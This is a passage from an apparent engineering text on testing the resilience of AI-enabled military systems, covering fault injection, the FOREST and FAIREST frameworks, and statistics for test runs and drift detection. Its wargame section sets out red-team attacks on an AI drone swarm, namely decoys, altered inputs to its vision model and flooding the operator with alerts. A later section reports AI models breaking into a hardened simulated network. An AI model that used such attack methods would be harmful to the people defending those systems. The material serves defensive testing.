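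The tester also has to decide where to inject the fault. Many standard tests only change the surroundings, but Beling and Standard (2022), in *Measurable Requirements for Operational Resilience*, point out that resilience tests have to change the system's internal states. For the minefield, the options include these:

| Where the tester injects the fault | Example | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
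| Surroundings | Smoke over a practice field | Little, but it is hard to repeat exactly |
| Pictures | Artificial fog added to stored images | The camera |
| Verdicts | "Clear" in place of "mined" | The camera, the estimator and any monitor on its input |
| Planner's map | An uncleared location marked safe | Everything that feeds the map |

T-1 injects verdicts while the pictures look normal, so it shouldn't trigger a monitor that checks the pictures. The system could pass T-1 even if that monitor has never worked. The team needs a second test that uses foggy pictures to check the monitor.

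Testers can inject faults only if the software provides injection points. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover non-functional requirements such as security, performance and resilience, and most of those concern security. Agent frameworks also rarely let testers simulate partial failures, such as a tool that times out. A buyer should therefore ask for injection points in the contract, especially if the supplier delivers the learned component sealed.

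### FOREST and its testable elements

SERC's Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) divides the response to adversity into steps that a team can test separately. SERC's *Developmental Test and Evaluation (DTE&A) and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2021) documents the original project, which focused on cyberattacks against weapons, though its main findings apply to resilience more broadly. *Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) Part I* (McDermott, Clifford and colleagues, 2022) treats FOREST as a philosophy for development as well as testing. A team that waits until the system is finished to consider testing may find its requirements untestable. Under the US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), testers work with the people who write requirements to make sure a practical test programme is possible.

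FOREST has eight elements, which SERC calls TREEs. The first is sensing, where testers measure how quickly and accurately the system detects a problem. Beling and colleagues suggest dividing the number of loss scenarios the system senses by the number the testers emulate. If testers inject foggy pictures 40 times and the monitor raises 34 alarms, the ratio is 0.85. A monitor that always raised an alarm would score a perfect 1, so testers also need runs without faults.

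The second element, isolation, means locating the problem. More diagnosis gives a better answer but takes time, so testers weigh its value against the delay. For the third element, testers count the options available in each loss scenario. In the minefield, a dirty lens rules out both the expert mode and the estimator.

The next three elements, evaluation, confidence and readiness, cover the fallback modes and the people who use them. In evaluation, testers check that each mode is technically available and that operators find it usable and can tell when it fails. Confidence covers self-tests, training and whether operators choose modes consistently. If ten operators receive the same alarm, and six switch to vehicle-only mode while four hold the troops where they are, there is a problem with the design or the training, and testing the monitor would not reveal it. Readiness covers whether the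 mode is available in operation and whether the mission can survive and adapt with it.

In the seventh element, execution, testers emulate the loss scenarios and run the fallback modes. They record how many modes they have covered and whether the system stays stable. Beling and Standard suggest no measures for the eighth element, but SERC's later version for AI ends with retesting.

Testers can use a similar approach with the operators. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) proposes lowering the quality of an AI's help and measuring how well people perform the task. Performance without AI serves as a placebo check, since it shouldn't change when the AI gets worse. One version of the method tests a sustained drop in quality, and another tests single misleading episodes. The minefield team needs both, because the operators who struggle during an hour of fog may not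 be the ones who are misled by one confident false verdict.

Requirements based on these elements measure parts of the response, but Beling and Standard warn that they "do not measure resilience". Engineers have to combine the results with other test data. A system could sense every fault and have three good fallback modes, but still lose soldiers because it switches too slowly.

The main published example doesn't settle how well FOREST predicts performance either, because the system it tests is fictional. *Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) Part II* (McDermott, Clifford and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to Silverfish, the remotely operated minefield. The example is useful for learning the method.

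### Breaking the adversity chain

Standard and Beling's adversity chain offers a way to test the whole response. The chain runs from a loss scenario to a hazardous action, then to a hazard and finally to a loss. The system is resilient to that scenario if it breaks the chain before the loss. The test runs in simulation:

1. A test support system injects a loss scenario.
2. The sentinel responds. The time it takes to recover varies from run to run, following a distribution that the engineers set.
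3. The sentinel counts the hazardous actions and records how long the system spends in a hazardous state.
4. The engineers repeat this many times, with and without the fallback mode. This is a Monte Carlo analysis, which uses many random runs to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

Suppose fog lasts 20 minutes, and the planner wrongly declares a road clear once every four minutes while it relies on the estimator. Without a fallback mode, it makes five false declarations. If the sentinel detects the fog and switches modes within five minutes, the planner makes only one.

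Recovery times should be reported as a distribution because an average can be misleading. The time budget for a soldier walking towards a mine allowed 15 seconds for the whole response, including 6 seconds for the operator to order a halt. Suppose trials show that operators actually take between 3 and 10 seconds, with every value equally likely. Detection takes 4.5 seconds and stopping takes 3, so the total ranges from 10.5 to 17.5 seconds, with an average of 14. The average is within the limit, but in 36% of runs the operator takes more than 7.5 seconds and the soldier reaches the mine. An automatic halt that took half a second would stop the troops after 8 seconds every time.

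The third step has a weakness when the sentinel counts the hazardous actions. A sentinel that failed to recognise the scenario would record none, so a poor sentinel could get the best result. In a simulation, the simulator should keep its own count, because it holds the position of every mine.

Engineers can also use the simulation to decide what to buy, for example by testing whether a faster monitor or a better fallback mode removes more hazardous time for the same weight, power or money. Standard and Beling describe this procedure but report no results from it. Sherburne, Clifford and colleagues note in *The “FOREST” Concept and Meta‐Model for Lifecycle Evaluation of Resilience* that engineers still lack integrated modelling and simulation tools for resilience, so a team would probably have to build part of the test system itself.

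### FAIREST, the version for AI-enabled systems

SERC adapted FOREST, which was not specific to learned components, into FAIREST for AI-enabled systems. SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2026) lists FAIREST's eight testable requirements. The tests in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Testable requirement | A possible test in the minefield |
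|---|---|
| Degradation detection | Inject foggy pictures and check for an alarm within five seconds |
| Root cause attribution | Inject fog, a dirty lens and a faulty update in turn, and count correct diagnoses |
| Response | Check that the sentinel avoids modes that depend on the failed part |
| Evaluation | Measure how long the vehicle takes to clear a route without predictions |
| Operator confidence | Give several operators the same alarm and compare their choices |
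| Operator readiness | Hand the expert all 100 locations without warning and measure accuracy |
| Execution assurance | Switch modes during a crossing and check that the map stays correct |
| Retesting | Repeat the tests after a repair or retraining |

Root cause attribution may be the hardest of these for a learned component, because an estimator can fail in fog without any part being broken.

SERC's final report, from December 2025, describes nine elements instead of eight. It divides them among three phases, which are resilience planning, resilient response and human-AI teaming. The elements are interconnected, so a team doesn't simply work through them in order. The report also classifies "catalysts", the disturbances that can set off a failure, and testers can use these categories to choose which ones to inject.

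In the multi-agent minefield demonstration, the FAIREST strategy encountered fewer mines than the degraded model, but the result is hard to judge because SERC's summary gives no mine counts or crossing times.

A more informative experiment would compare four systems on the same simulated minefields:

- the estimator in clear air
- the estimator in fog, with no response
- the estimator in fog, with the sentinel and fallback modes
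- the ground vehicle working without predictions from the start

The last comparison matters most to a buyer. If the vehicle alone does as well as the full system, the team could leave out the estimator and everything built to protect against it.

The project leaves two other important tasks to future research: setting threshold values for a model, so that a tester knows what counts as a pass, and modelling cyberattacks with specialists in cyber testing. The student competition had also left resilience testing for later. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering* (Saliba, 2025) lists as future work how to identify failures under disturbance and how to assess how trust falls and recovers.

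### A resilience score

A team that compares many designs will want to summarise each run in one number. A simple resilience score divides the performance achieved over time by the performance required over time:

R = Σ aᵢtᵢ / Σ rᵢtᵢ

Here tᵢ is the length of each stage of the mission, aᵢ the performance achieved in it and rᵢ the performance required. Because aᵢ can't exceed rᵢ, a very good first hour can't make up for a bad second hour.

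Suppose the harbour drone flies a 120-minute patrol and must perform at 100% throughout. It does so for 60 minutes, until fog reduces the boat detector's performance to 60% of the requirement. Thirty minutes later, the monitor detects the problem and the drone switches to radar, which provides 85% for the remaining 30 minutes.

R = (60 × 1 + 30 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.85) / 120 = 103.5 / 120 = 0.86

With no fallback mode, the score would be 0.80. Detecting the fault 20 minutes sooner would give 10 minutes at 60% and 50 minutes at 85%, for a score of 0.90. A perfect radar mode that still started after 30 minutes of fog would also score 0.90. The score therefore lets a team compare improvements, and here it could choose the cheaper of these two.

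The result depends on what the stakeholders require. If they accept 80% performance in fog, the same patrol scores 102 / 108, or 0.94. Lower requirements in bad conditions can be reasonable, but the stakeholders must set them before the test.

A single score also hides how the performance was lost. These three patrols all score 0.86:

| Patrol | Performance |
|---|---|
| With the radar fallback | 60 minutes at 100%, 30 at 60%, 30 at 85% |
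| Steady but weak | 120 minutes at 86.25% |
| Complete blackout | 103.5 minutes at 100%, 16.5 at 0% |

A smuggler who could predict the blackout would have more than 16 minutes to cross the harbour unseen. Gorman and Payne's measures of the lowest point and the speed of recovery would distinguish between these patrols, so the team should report both measures as well.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) found a similar problem with agents that act in simulated environments. Two methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, had comparable success rates but recovered in different ways. CoPAL had a low recovery cost and withstood the most stress, but it needed many simulated steps. No method was best on every measure.

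The score's most serious weakness is that it can hide a brief fatal error. Suppose the minefield system works perfectly for 119 minutes, but for one minute declares a mined road clear and a soldier steps on a mine. If the other 119 minutes count in full, the score is 119 / 120, or about 0.99. A run that ends in an unacceptable loss should fail whatever its score, and a good average across many runs shouldn't offset that failure.

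Performance must also include whether the results are correct. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that an AI system used in finance can fail while the service appears fully available, because controls designed for outages check only that the system responded. The boat detector also returns an answer for every picture in the fog, so the patrol would score a perfect 1 if only responses were counted. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies failure rates and the mean time between failures to status data from platforms such as OpenAI. Those data are useful for measuring outages, but wrong answers may never appear in them.

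### How many runs are enough

Showing that a failure is rare takes many runs. The calculation showing that the estimator had to find 59 mines in a row works for any failure rate p. If runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this chance falls to 5%, the level needed for 95% confidence, after about 3/p runs.

| Claim about the failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
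|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 29,960 | about 47,440 |

The team should set the number of runs and permitted failures before testing starts. If it keeps adding runs until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. If it changes the design after a failure, it can't simply count the earlier successes towards the new design's total.

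If a crossing takes two hours, 2,995 real crossings would take about 250 days of continuous testing. The same number of simulated crossings would take about 50 minutes at one second each.

Injecting faults also reduces the number of test runs needed. Suppose fog that defeats the estimator occurs on one crossing in 50. If the team injects this fog 59 times and the system responds correctly every time, the team can be 95% confident that the response fails in fewer than 1 in 20 such cases. The chance of a loss from fog on any crossing is then below 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000. Showing this with ordinary crossings would take 2,995 runs without such a loss.

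This calculation requires a reliable figure for how often the fog occurs, and the injected fog must resemble real fog. It also covers only one loss scenario. If there are ten scenarios, each limited to 1 in 1,000, the total could be as high as 1 in 100. An attack has no set frequency like the fog's 1 in 50, because the enemy decides when to act. The team can claim only that its response to that attack fails less than 1 time in 20, and red-team exercises have to look for other attacks.

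Comparing two designs can take hundreds of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fallback mode cuts losses from 10% of crossings to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 435 runs with the mode and 435 without it. Using the same mine positions and weather in both sets usually reduces this number, because differences between minefields no longer hide the mode's effect.

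Importance sampling also reduces the number of runs needed. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then give those runs less weight. Suppose dense fog occurs on 1% of crossings but appears in half of 1,000 simulated ones. Each failure in fog then counts as 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02 of a failure. If the system fails in 25 of the 500 foggy runs and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 1 in 2,000.

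The method is risky if the team has misjudged which conditions are dangerous. Each clear-air run has a weight of 1.98 (0.99 / 0.5), so one failure in clear air would raise the estimate to about 1 in 400. Researchers have used importance sampling to test how automated cars change lanes, and *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) draws on that work to test other decision-making agents.

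### What simulation cannot show

More runs reduce the random error in a simulated result, but they don't correct the simulator's assumptions. In the earlier example of two mine detectors, 4% of mines would get past both if their errors were independent, but 11% would if mud caused half of each detector's failures. A simulator that assumed independence would give 4% in either case. With mud, a million simulated mines would reduce the random error to about 0.04 percentage points, but the result would be 7 points too low.

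The simulator can also omit the same hazards as the hazard analysis. If nobody thought of mud on the lens, it won't be among the loss scenarios, and the simulator probably won't include it either. Language models that generate test cases may not solve this. In INCOSE's *INSIGHT* (2026), Tyler Cody and Peter Beling ask whether a generated set of tests covers the operating envelope or only repeats normal behaviour. They argue that engineers need to evaluate both the system and the process that produced the tests.

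A learned component may also react to details that engineers never thought to reproduce. Artificial fog might look convincing to a person but affect the estimator differently from real fog. The simulated operator is a guess until someone measures real operators, who may be bored, frightened or busy with the radio.

A few real trials can expose a bad simulator. Suppose the simulator predicts that the monitor will detect fog 90% of the time, but it does so in only 12 of 20 real trials. If the prediction were correct, a result this poor would occur in about one in 2,400 sets of 20 trials, so the team should stop trusting the simulator's figure. Good results are less conclusive, because even 20 detections in 20 trials would support only the conclusion that the detection rate is above about 86%. The team should use its few real trials to check the assumptions that affect the simulated result most,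 such as the operator's reaction time, before running any in good weather.

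## Attacks the analysis does not foresee

Testers can only inject adversity that somebody has thought of. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that provides the most direct published evidence of how much an STPA-Sec analysis leaves out.

### The wargame

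The system was a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base, with one human operator. An AI agent turned the operator's instructions into mission commands, a vision model searched the sensor data for intruders, and alerts went back to the operator.

The defenders used STPA-Sec to predict attacks and choose protections. The attackers used a modified version and had incomplete knowledge of the design, so they worked out five responsibilities that any such drone must have: planning the mission, avoiding obstacles, turning the plan into actions, staying stable on the route, and recognising what to report. The defenders' design contained all five. Keeping a design secret therefore gives limited protection, because an attacker can infer much of it from the system's purpose.

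The two teams agreed closely about what could go wrong, but much less about how an enemy would cause it.

| What the attackers named | Number | Also identified by the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| Hazards | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Attacks | 21 | 10 (48%) |

The defenders missed one hazard, "drone becomes uncontrollable". This is an odd omission for a method that treats accidents as failures of control, and it could be a serious one. Analysts work from hazards to unsafe commands and then to scenarios, so if they miss a hazard, they can also miss all the commands and scenarios they would have derived from it.

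The teams also listed the four losses in different orders. The defenders put loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers put loss of information first. If these orders reflect priorities, defenders who fund protections in the order of their list will spend least on preventing the loss the attackers most want to cause. The defenders shouldn't copy the attackers' order, because a death is worse than most leaks, but they should check whether a cheap protection against information loss would stop an attacker whose main aim is to cause it.

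Walsh and colleagues judged 20 of the 21 attacks relevant to the system. Three succeeded, seven succeeded in part and 11 failed. Three of the attacks aimed at the same unsafe control action, in which the drone issues no alert although an unidentified person is present:

- **Disguise as friendly forces.** This failed because the defenders had a system of visual tags for identifying their own people.
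- **Altered input to the vision model.** The defenders had considered special training and filtering of the images, but nobody could tell on paper whether these would work. The outcome depends on practical tests.
- **Decoys.** The drone automatically leaves its route to investigate unclear signals, so an enemy can draw it away from the real threat. The defenders had no protection against this, and the attack succeeded.

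### Two readings of the result

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks and steers attackers towards the whole system instead of the AI model alone. The second conclusion has better support, because only about a quarter of the attacks on the published list target a learned model directly. The others target parts of the system such as navigation, batteries, radio links and the operator's attention.

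Red teams rarely test both the AI component and the system around it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. All the AI red teams attacked an AI component, but none reported scanning the wider system or analysing its vulnerabilities. The cyber teams did some of this work, but none attacked an AI component. Real attackers use whichever part is weakest.

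The first conclusion is harder to assess because the wargame had no comparison group that tried to predict the same attacks with STRIDE or ordinary brainstorming. Without one, foreseeing 48% of the attacks might be excellent or poor. Distinguishing a method that foresees 48% of attacks from one that foresees 30% would require about 115 attacks for each method, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

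STPA-Sec did not foresee 11 of the 21 attacks, but this does not by itself show that the method failed, because an unforeseen attack can still fail. Only 10 attacks had any success, so at least one unforeseen attack must have failed. From the totals alone, the number of unforeseen attacks that at least partly succeeded could be anything from 0 to 10. If foresight made no difference to the outcome, we would expect about five (11 × 10 / 21). Walsh and colleagues don't give the actual number, which would be more informative about the method than either total.

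They also don't report how many attacks only the defenders thought of. With that figure, we could estimate how many attacks both teams missed, using the same animal-population calculation we applied earlier to FMEA and STPA.

This was one scenario with one pair of teams, and the attackers used the same theory as the defenders. Even if the 21 attacks were a random sample of everything an enemy might try, the true share of unforeseen attacks could be between about 30% and 74%. An enemy who reasons differently might surprise the defenders more often. The count of successes is also uncertain because it has no category for attacks whose outcome depends on a physical trial.

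But even 30% would be far too high for a team to treat its list of attacks as complete, whether or not STPA-Sec is better than competing methods.

### Why careful analysts miss attacks

Walsh and colleagues explain that the teams named similar hazards because hazards don't depend on how engineers build the system. Attacks usually do depend on the design. STPA-Sec can lead an analyst to the entry "no alert when an intruder is present", but none of its four steps generates ways to cause that, such as a decoy, so the analyst still has to think of them. A catalogue such as MITRE's ATLAS helps by supplying techniques already recorded, but it leaves out new ones.

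Learned components make attacks harder to foresee. According to Sinha and colleagues, common software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a wrong access setting, while AI models routinely fail in ways people don't predict. Such failures are often hard to explain even afterwards.

Analysts can also know a fact without seeing the danger in it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) calls these risks "unknown knowns". The decoy appears to be an example. The defenders presumably knew that their drone investigated unclear signals, and probably considered this a useful feature. But it also lets anyone who can produce an unclear signal influence where the drone goes. A control diagram would show the signal as sensor data from the ground and would have no arrow for enemy commands.

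Diagrams have this weakness because engineers draw the connections they intended, while an attacker can use any connection that exists, including one through people. *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* (2018) describes an earlier wargame about an industrial plant in which at least two of the attackers' five strategies relied on coercing or deceiving the plant's employees. A diagram of the plant's machines and controllers would not show these routes.

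The attacker also benefits from moving second, because defenders have to commit to their protections before the attacker chooses among the attacks that remain. Suppose the defenders have a 48% chance of foreseeing each workable attack, independently of the others. If the attacker has three to choose from, the chance that the defenders foresaw all three is 0.48³, or about 11%. A team with an 80% chance of foreseeing each attack has about the same chance of foreseeing all of them when the attacker has ten options, since 0.8¹⁰ is also about 11%. Better foresight helps, but defenders can't rely on it alone.

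### Defences that work whatever the attack

Defenders may not need to foresee an attack if, as Young and Leveson argue, engineers can change the structure that lets it succeed. A rule that a drone may leave its sector only when another drone is covering it would have blunted the decoy attack, even if nobody had thought of decoys. The same rule would help when a drone chases a deer or has to return to base with a low battery.

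Losses also change more slowly than attack techniques. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2026) expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to change their goals fundamentally. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) applies the same reasoning to protecting an AI data centre from a hostile state, treating goals and losses as the strategy, and threats and technical controls as tactics.

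This is a good argument for constraints and recovery, but it holds only under certain conditions. Each of these illustrative rules for the drone swarm would work against many causes but has a weak point.

| Loss | Rule | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Drones keep a set distance from people | False distance readings |
| Loss of a drone | A drone that loses contact lands at a prepared site | An enemy waiting at the site |
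| An intruder gets through | A drone leaves its sector only when another covers it | An attack that grounds the whole swarm |
| Leaked information | Each drone stores only what its task requires | A leak of the data that it does require |

This kind of defence, too, depends on somebody having listed the hazard. If the defenders leave out "drone becomes uncontrollable", nobody will write a constraint against it. As with run-time assurance, the constraint must also rely on measurements that the attacker can't falsify, which may exclude satellite navigation.

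Some attacks in the wargame aimed to trigger the drones' own safety responses. The fallback mode therefore has to keep some watch on the perimeter, so that triggering it does not give the enemy what it wants.

The damage must also be reversible, or the defence must act before it occurs. A team can replace a drone or resume a patrol, but it can't recover a secret once the enemy has read it. A leak may also cause no strange behaviour for a monitor to detect. Recovery therefore helps least with leaks, the loss that the attackers in the wargame listed first, so the system has to protect secrets by limiting access in advance.

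The usual proposal is to have people handle surprises that meet none of these conditions. Sharma and Pursiainen would let machines handle tasks that need a response within milliseconds, but have people set the goals, limits and escalation rules in a crisis that nobody modelled. They acknowledge that stress and too much information make human judgement worse. In the wargame, one operator supervised the whole swarm, and one of the attackers' ideas was to overwhelm that person with alerts. Any plan that relies on the operator during an unforeseen attack should therefore allow for the possibility that the operator is the target.

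### How quickly assumptions about attackers date

Analysts leave out some attacks because they once took too much skill, time or money to be worth considering. That judgement can quickly become wrong. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two OpenAI models could take over a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

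AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had completed even AISI's small, weakly defended network until April, when one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

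Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A defender who had ruled out a patient, inventive intruder because few enemies could afford one would have to reconsider that assumption.

The test also exposed an unintended path of the kind that diagrams leave out. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services directly, without first breaking into the outer machines. The path existed even though a security company had helped build the network and the NCSC had helped review its architecture.

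The result is limited evidence about real attacks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but nobody responding to alarms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The models also attacked a company network, not a drone or a learned component. In the drone swarm's case, the finding matters most for the ordinary computers around the mission, such as the update server and the machines that store the trained models.

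Another evaluation had a similar result, though. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, also compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, on real software and hardware. In its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, although neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Forecasts of AI cyber capability have also become outdated quickly. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete on its own, based on how long they take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that newer models then outpaced that rate too. If a system enters service two years after its hazard analysis, attackers'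 models could by then handle tasks 8 times as long at the first rate, or about 34 times as long at the second.

Safeguards on commercial models may slow attackers for only a short time. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to become similarly capable during 2027. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

However, techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports that, in the NCSC's annual review, none of the AI use seen in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. This is compatible with the test results, because a model can make a familiar kind of attack much cheaper without enabling a new kind. A team can therefore probably keep its lists of losses and hazards, but should revisit every entry it dismissed as too difficult or expensive for an attacker.

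### Alternating analysis and attack

A team can't foresee every attack, but it can find more of them before the enemy does. The most practical way is to alternate between analysis and red-teaming, and to change the system model after every round.

Before each round, the defenders should write down every attack they expect and put the list away. Otherwise, in hindsight, they will think they foresaw more than they did. The attackers should be independent. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) recommends separating them from the development and mission teams, so that nobody softens a finding to protect a career or a working relationship. The attackers also need more than machine-learning expertise. The paper points out that an intruder may be able to subvert a learned component just by changing a threshold in a configuration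 file.

After the round, the defenders should trace each surprise to the step where the analysis missed it. For the decoy, the analysis listed the right hazard but overlooked the enemy's influence on the drone's route. The team should add that link to the control structure and then search for other rules that an outsider can trigger. In the minefield, they would find the rule that halts the troops whenever the estimator and the vehicle disagree. A missing hazard takes more work, because the team has to return to the first step and repeat all the later ones.

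The team should also record its assumptions. Analysts using *SAFE and Secure* document assumptions about the system that other methods leave implicit. The minefield team could do the same for assumptions about the enemy, such as "breaking into the update server would take a skilled team several weeks". If each assumption has a date and a link to the protections that depend on it, the team can quickly find what to review after a result like AISI's.

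Repairs need testing too, and *RvB* (2026) automates this for ordinary software. An attacking AI agent reports a working attack with the steps to reproduce it. A defending agent then finds the fault, writes a patch and checks that nothing else has broken. If the first repair fails, it can try up to three more times. Learned components often have no equivalent of a patch, so Sinha and colleagues advise teams to treat weaknesses in them as whole classes, record each specific attack separately, and use designs that don't rely on a perfectly secure model. For the drone swarm, the repair might be a second type of sensor, which the team would then have to analyse and attack as well.

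The number of attacks that only one team finds can help in deciding when to stop red teaming. Suppose several red teams submit 60 attacks between them, counting repeats, and 15 of these came from one team only. The chance that the next attack will be new is then roughly 15/60, or 25%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, and it applies only if the next attacker thinks like the previous ones. A low figure might only mean that the red teams share a background, so people with a different background should be brought in before the figure is trusted.

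A fixed schedule is a poor way to decide when to test again. Alex Hornberger of the US Defense Information Systems Agency warned in December 2026 that scheduled red-team exercises can become compliance drills that give only a snapshot, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats*. He wants continuous testing. A drone team that cannot stage attacks continuously could at least run a new round whenever one of its recorded assumptions about the enemy proves wrong.

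## Gradual loss of performance and changes after deployment

A learned component can degrade so slowly that no single day looks unusual, whereas a red-team attack either works or fails on the day. STPA is badly suited to finding such gradual degradation.

Suppose the error rate of the harbour drone's boat detector rises from 5% to 10% over a season, in every kind of weather. The table of unsafe control actions stays the same, because a missed boat was already a known danger and no new context has become dangerous. The table only marks whether a command is safe or unsafe in a given context, so it does not show that errors have become twice as frequent.

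FRAM, the method from Hollnagel's tradition, suits slow change better. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, one set of policies governs the coding agent's permissions, the review of its code and the alert thresholds. Over months, staff might grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but each also reduces safety. Suppose three independent safeguards each catch 90% of bad changes, so that one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each catches only 80%, eight in 1,000 get through, although no single safeguard's decline looks alarming.

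FRAM can describe this pattern, but only measurements over time can show that it is happening.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a component receives or in what those data mean. Let x be an image and y its ground truth.

| Kind | What changes | In the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | P(x), the mix of pictures | Salt builds up on the lens |
| Outcome drift | P(y), how often each answer is true | Fewer boats go out in winter |
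| Concept drift | P(y given x), what a picture means | The port installs buoys that look like small boats |

Outcome drift can do harm while accuracy stays constant. Suppose the detector finds 95% of boats and raises a false alarm on 5% of pictures without one. Its accuracy is 95% however many pictures show a boat. If half of them do, it is right 95% of the time when it reports a boat, but if only one in 20 does, it is right only half the time.

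The National Academies attribute distribution shift to gaps in the training data, training on simulations, and rare cases becoming common. They say the last of these often affects medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with different patients, such as veterans or people from rural areas.

A test for input drift compares recent pictures with older ones and doesn't need labels. But it misses pure concept drift and also reacts to harmless changes. In the supply-chain study described earlier, such tests gave almost no indication of how much harm a shift did. That study and the kidney disease study, both from 2026, found that performance losses can be large, but they compared one set of conditions with another and didn't follow a system in service week by week.

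### A drift test, week by week

With labels, engineers can test for errors directly. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, comes from factory quality control. Each week the team updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

Here eₜ is the number of errors in week t, and k is an allowance set somewhat above the normal weekly number. The total starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a limit h. After a single bad week the total usually falls back over the following normal weeks, but it keeps rising during a run of slightly bad ones.

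Suppose the boat detector judges 1,000 contacts a week, and staff later use port records to find which judgements were wrong. At 95% accuracy, they find about 50 errors a week. The team sets k at 60 and h at 14, which gives a false alarm less than once a decade on average if accuracy stays at 95%. Accuracy then starts falling by half a percentage point a week.

| Week | Accuracy | Errors that week | S | Extra errors so far |
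|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 94.0% | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 93.5% | 65 | 5 | 30 |
| 4 | 93.0% | 70 | 15 | 50 |
| 10 | 90.0% | 100 | 180 | 275 |

CUSUM raises the alarm in week 4, after 50 extra errors. A threshold alarm set at 90%, the lowest accuracy the port will accept, fires in week 10, after 275 extra errors. Real counts would scatter around the trend, so either alarm could come a week or two earlier or later. The team needs CUSUM to detect that the detector has changed, and the threshold alarm to detect that its accuracy has become unacceptable.

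These dates assume that staff know the true answers at the end of each week. If port records take six weeks to arrive, better statistics can't remove that delay. CUSUM then fires in week 10 and the threshold alarm in week 16, by which time 680 extra errors have passed.

Sometimes the labels never arrive. If staff check only the boats the drone reports, the boats it misses are never counted, and the measured error rate can improve while the real one gets worse. To avoid this, a person can label 100 randomly chosen pictures a week. But 100 pictures normally contain about five errors, give or take two by chance, and this drift adds only half an error a week, so the test will take longer to detect it. Disagreement with the radar is easier to track, though a fault in the radar could also cause it.

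A stable average can also hide a failure in a small group. Suppose ten of the 1,000 weekly contacts are small inflatable boats, the kind smugglers use, and the detector's accuracy on them drops from 95% to 50%. It now gets five inflatables wrong every week, but total errors rise only from 50 to 54.5, still below the allowance of 60, and the CUSUM test would take over a year on average to raise an alarm. A separate count for inflatables would show the problem within a week or two, provided that someone had defined the group beforehand and that labels exist for it.

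### Changes that make the analysis out of date

Drift occurs when the world changes but the component stays the same. People can also change the component or how they use it, and the hazard analysis then no longer matches the system.

Retraining is a planned change to the component. The National Academies found that systems in open environments need an "outer loop", in which engineers detect new kinds of input, collect data on them and retrain. Each retraining replaces the component that the team analysed. It can also cause the hidden failure just described, because a new version can have the same average accuracy even if it is slightly better at recognising common boats and much worse at recognising inflatables.

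A supplier's unannounced update is worse, because the buyer doesn't know anything has changed. A simple check is to run the same 300 stored pictures through the detector every day. If an update changes 1% of verdicts, there is a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, chance that the verdict changes on at least one stored picture. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the team has to compare rates over many runs.

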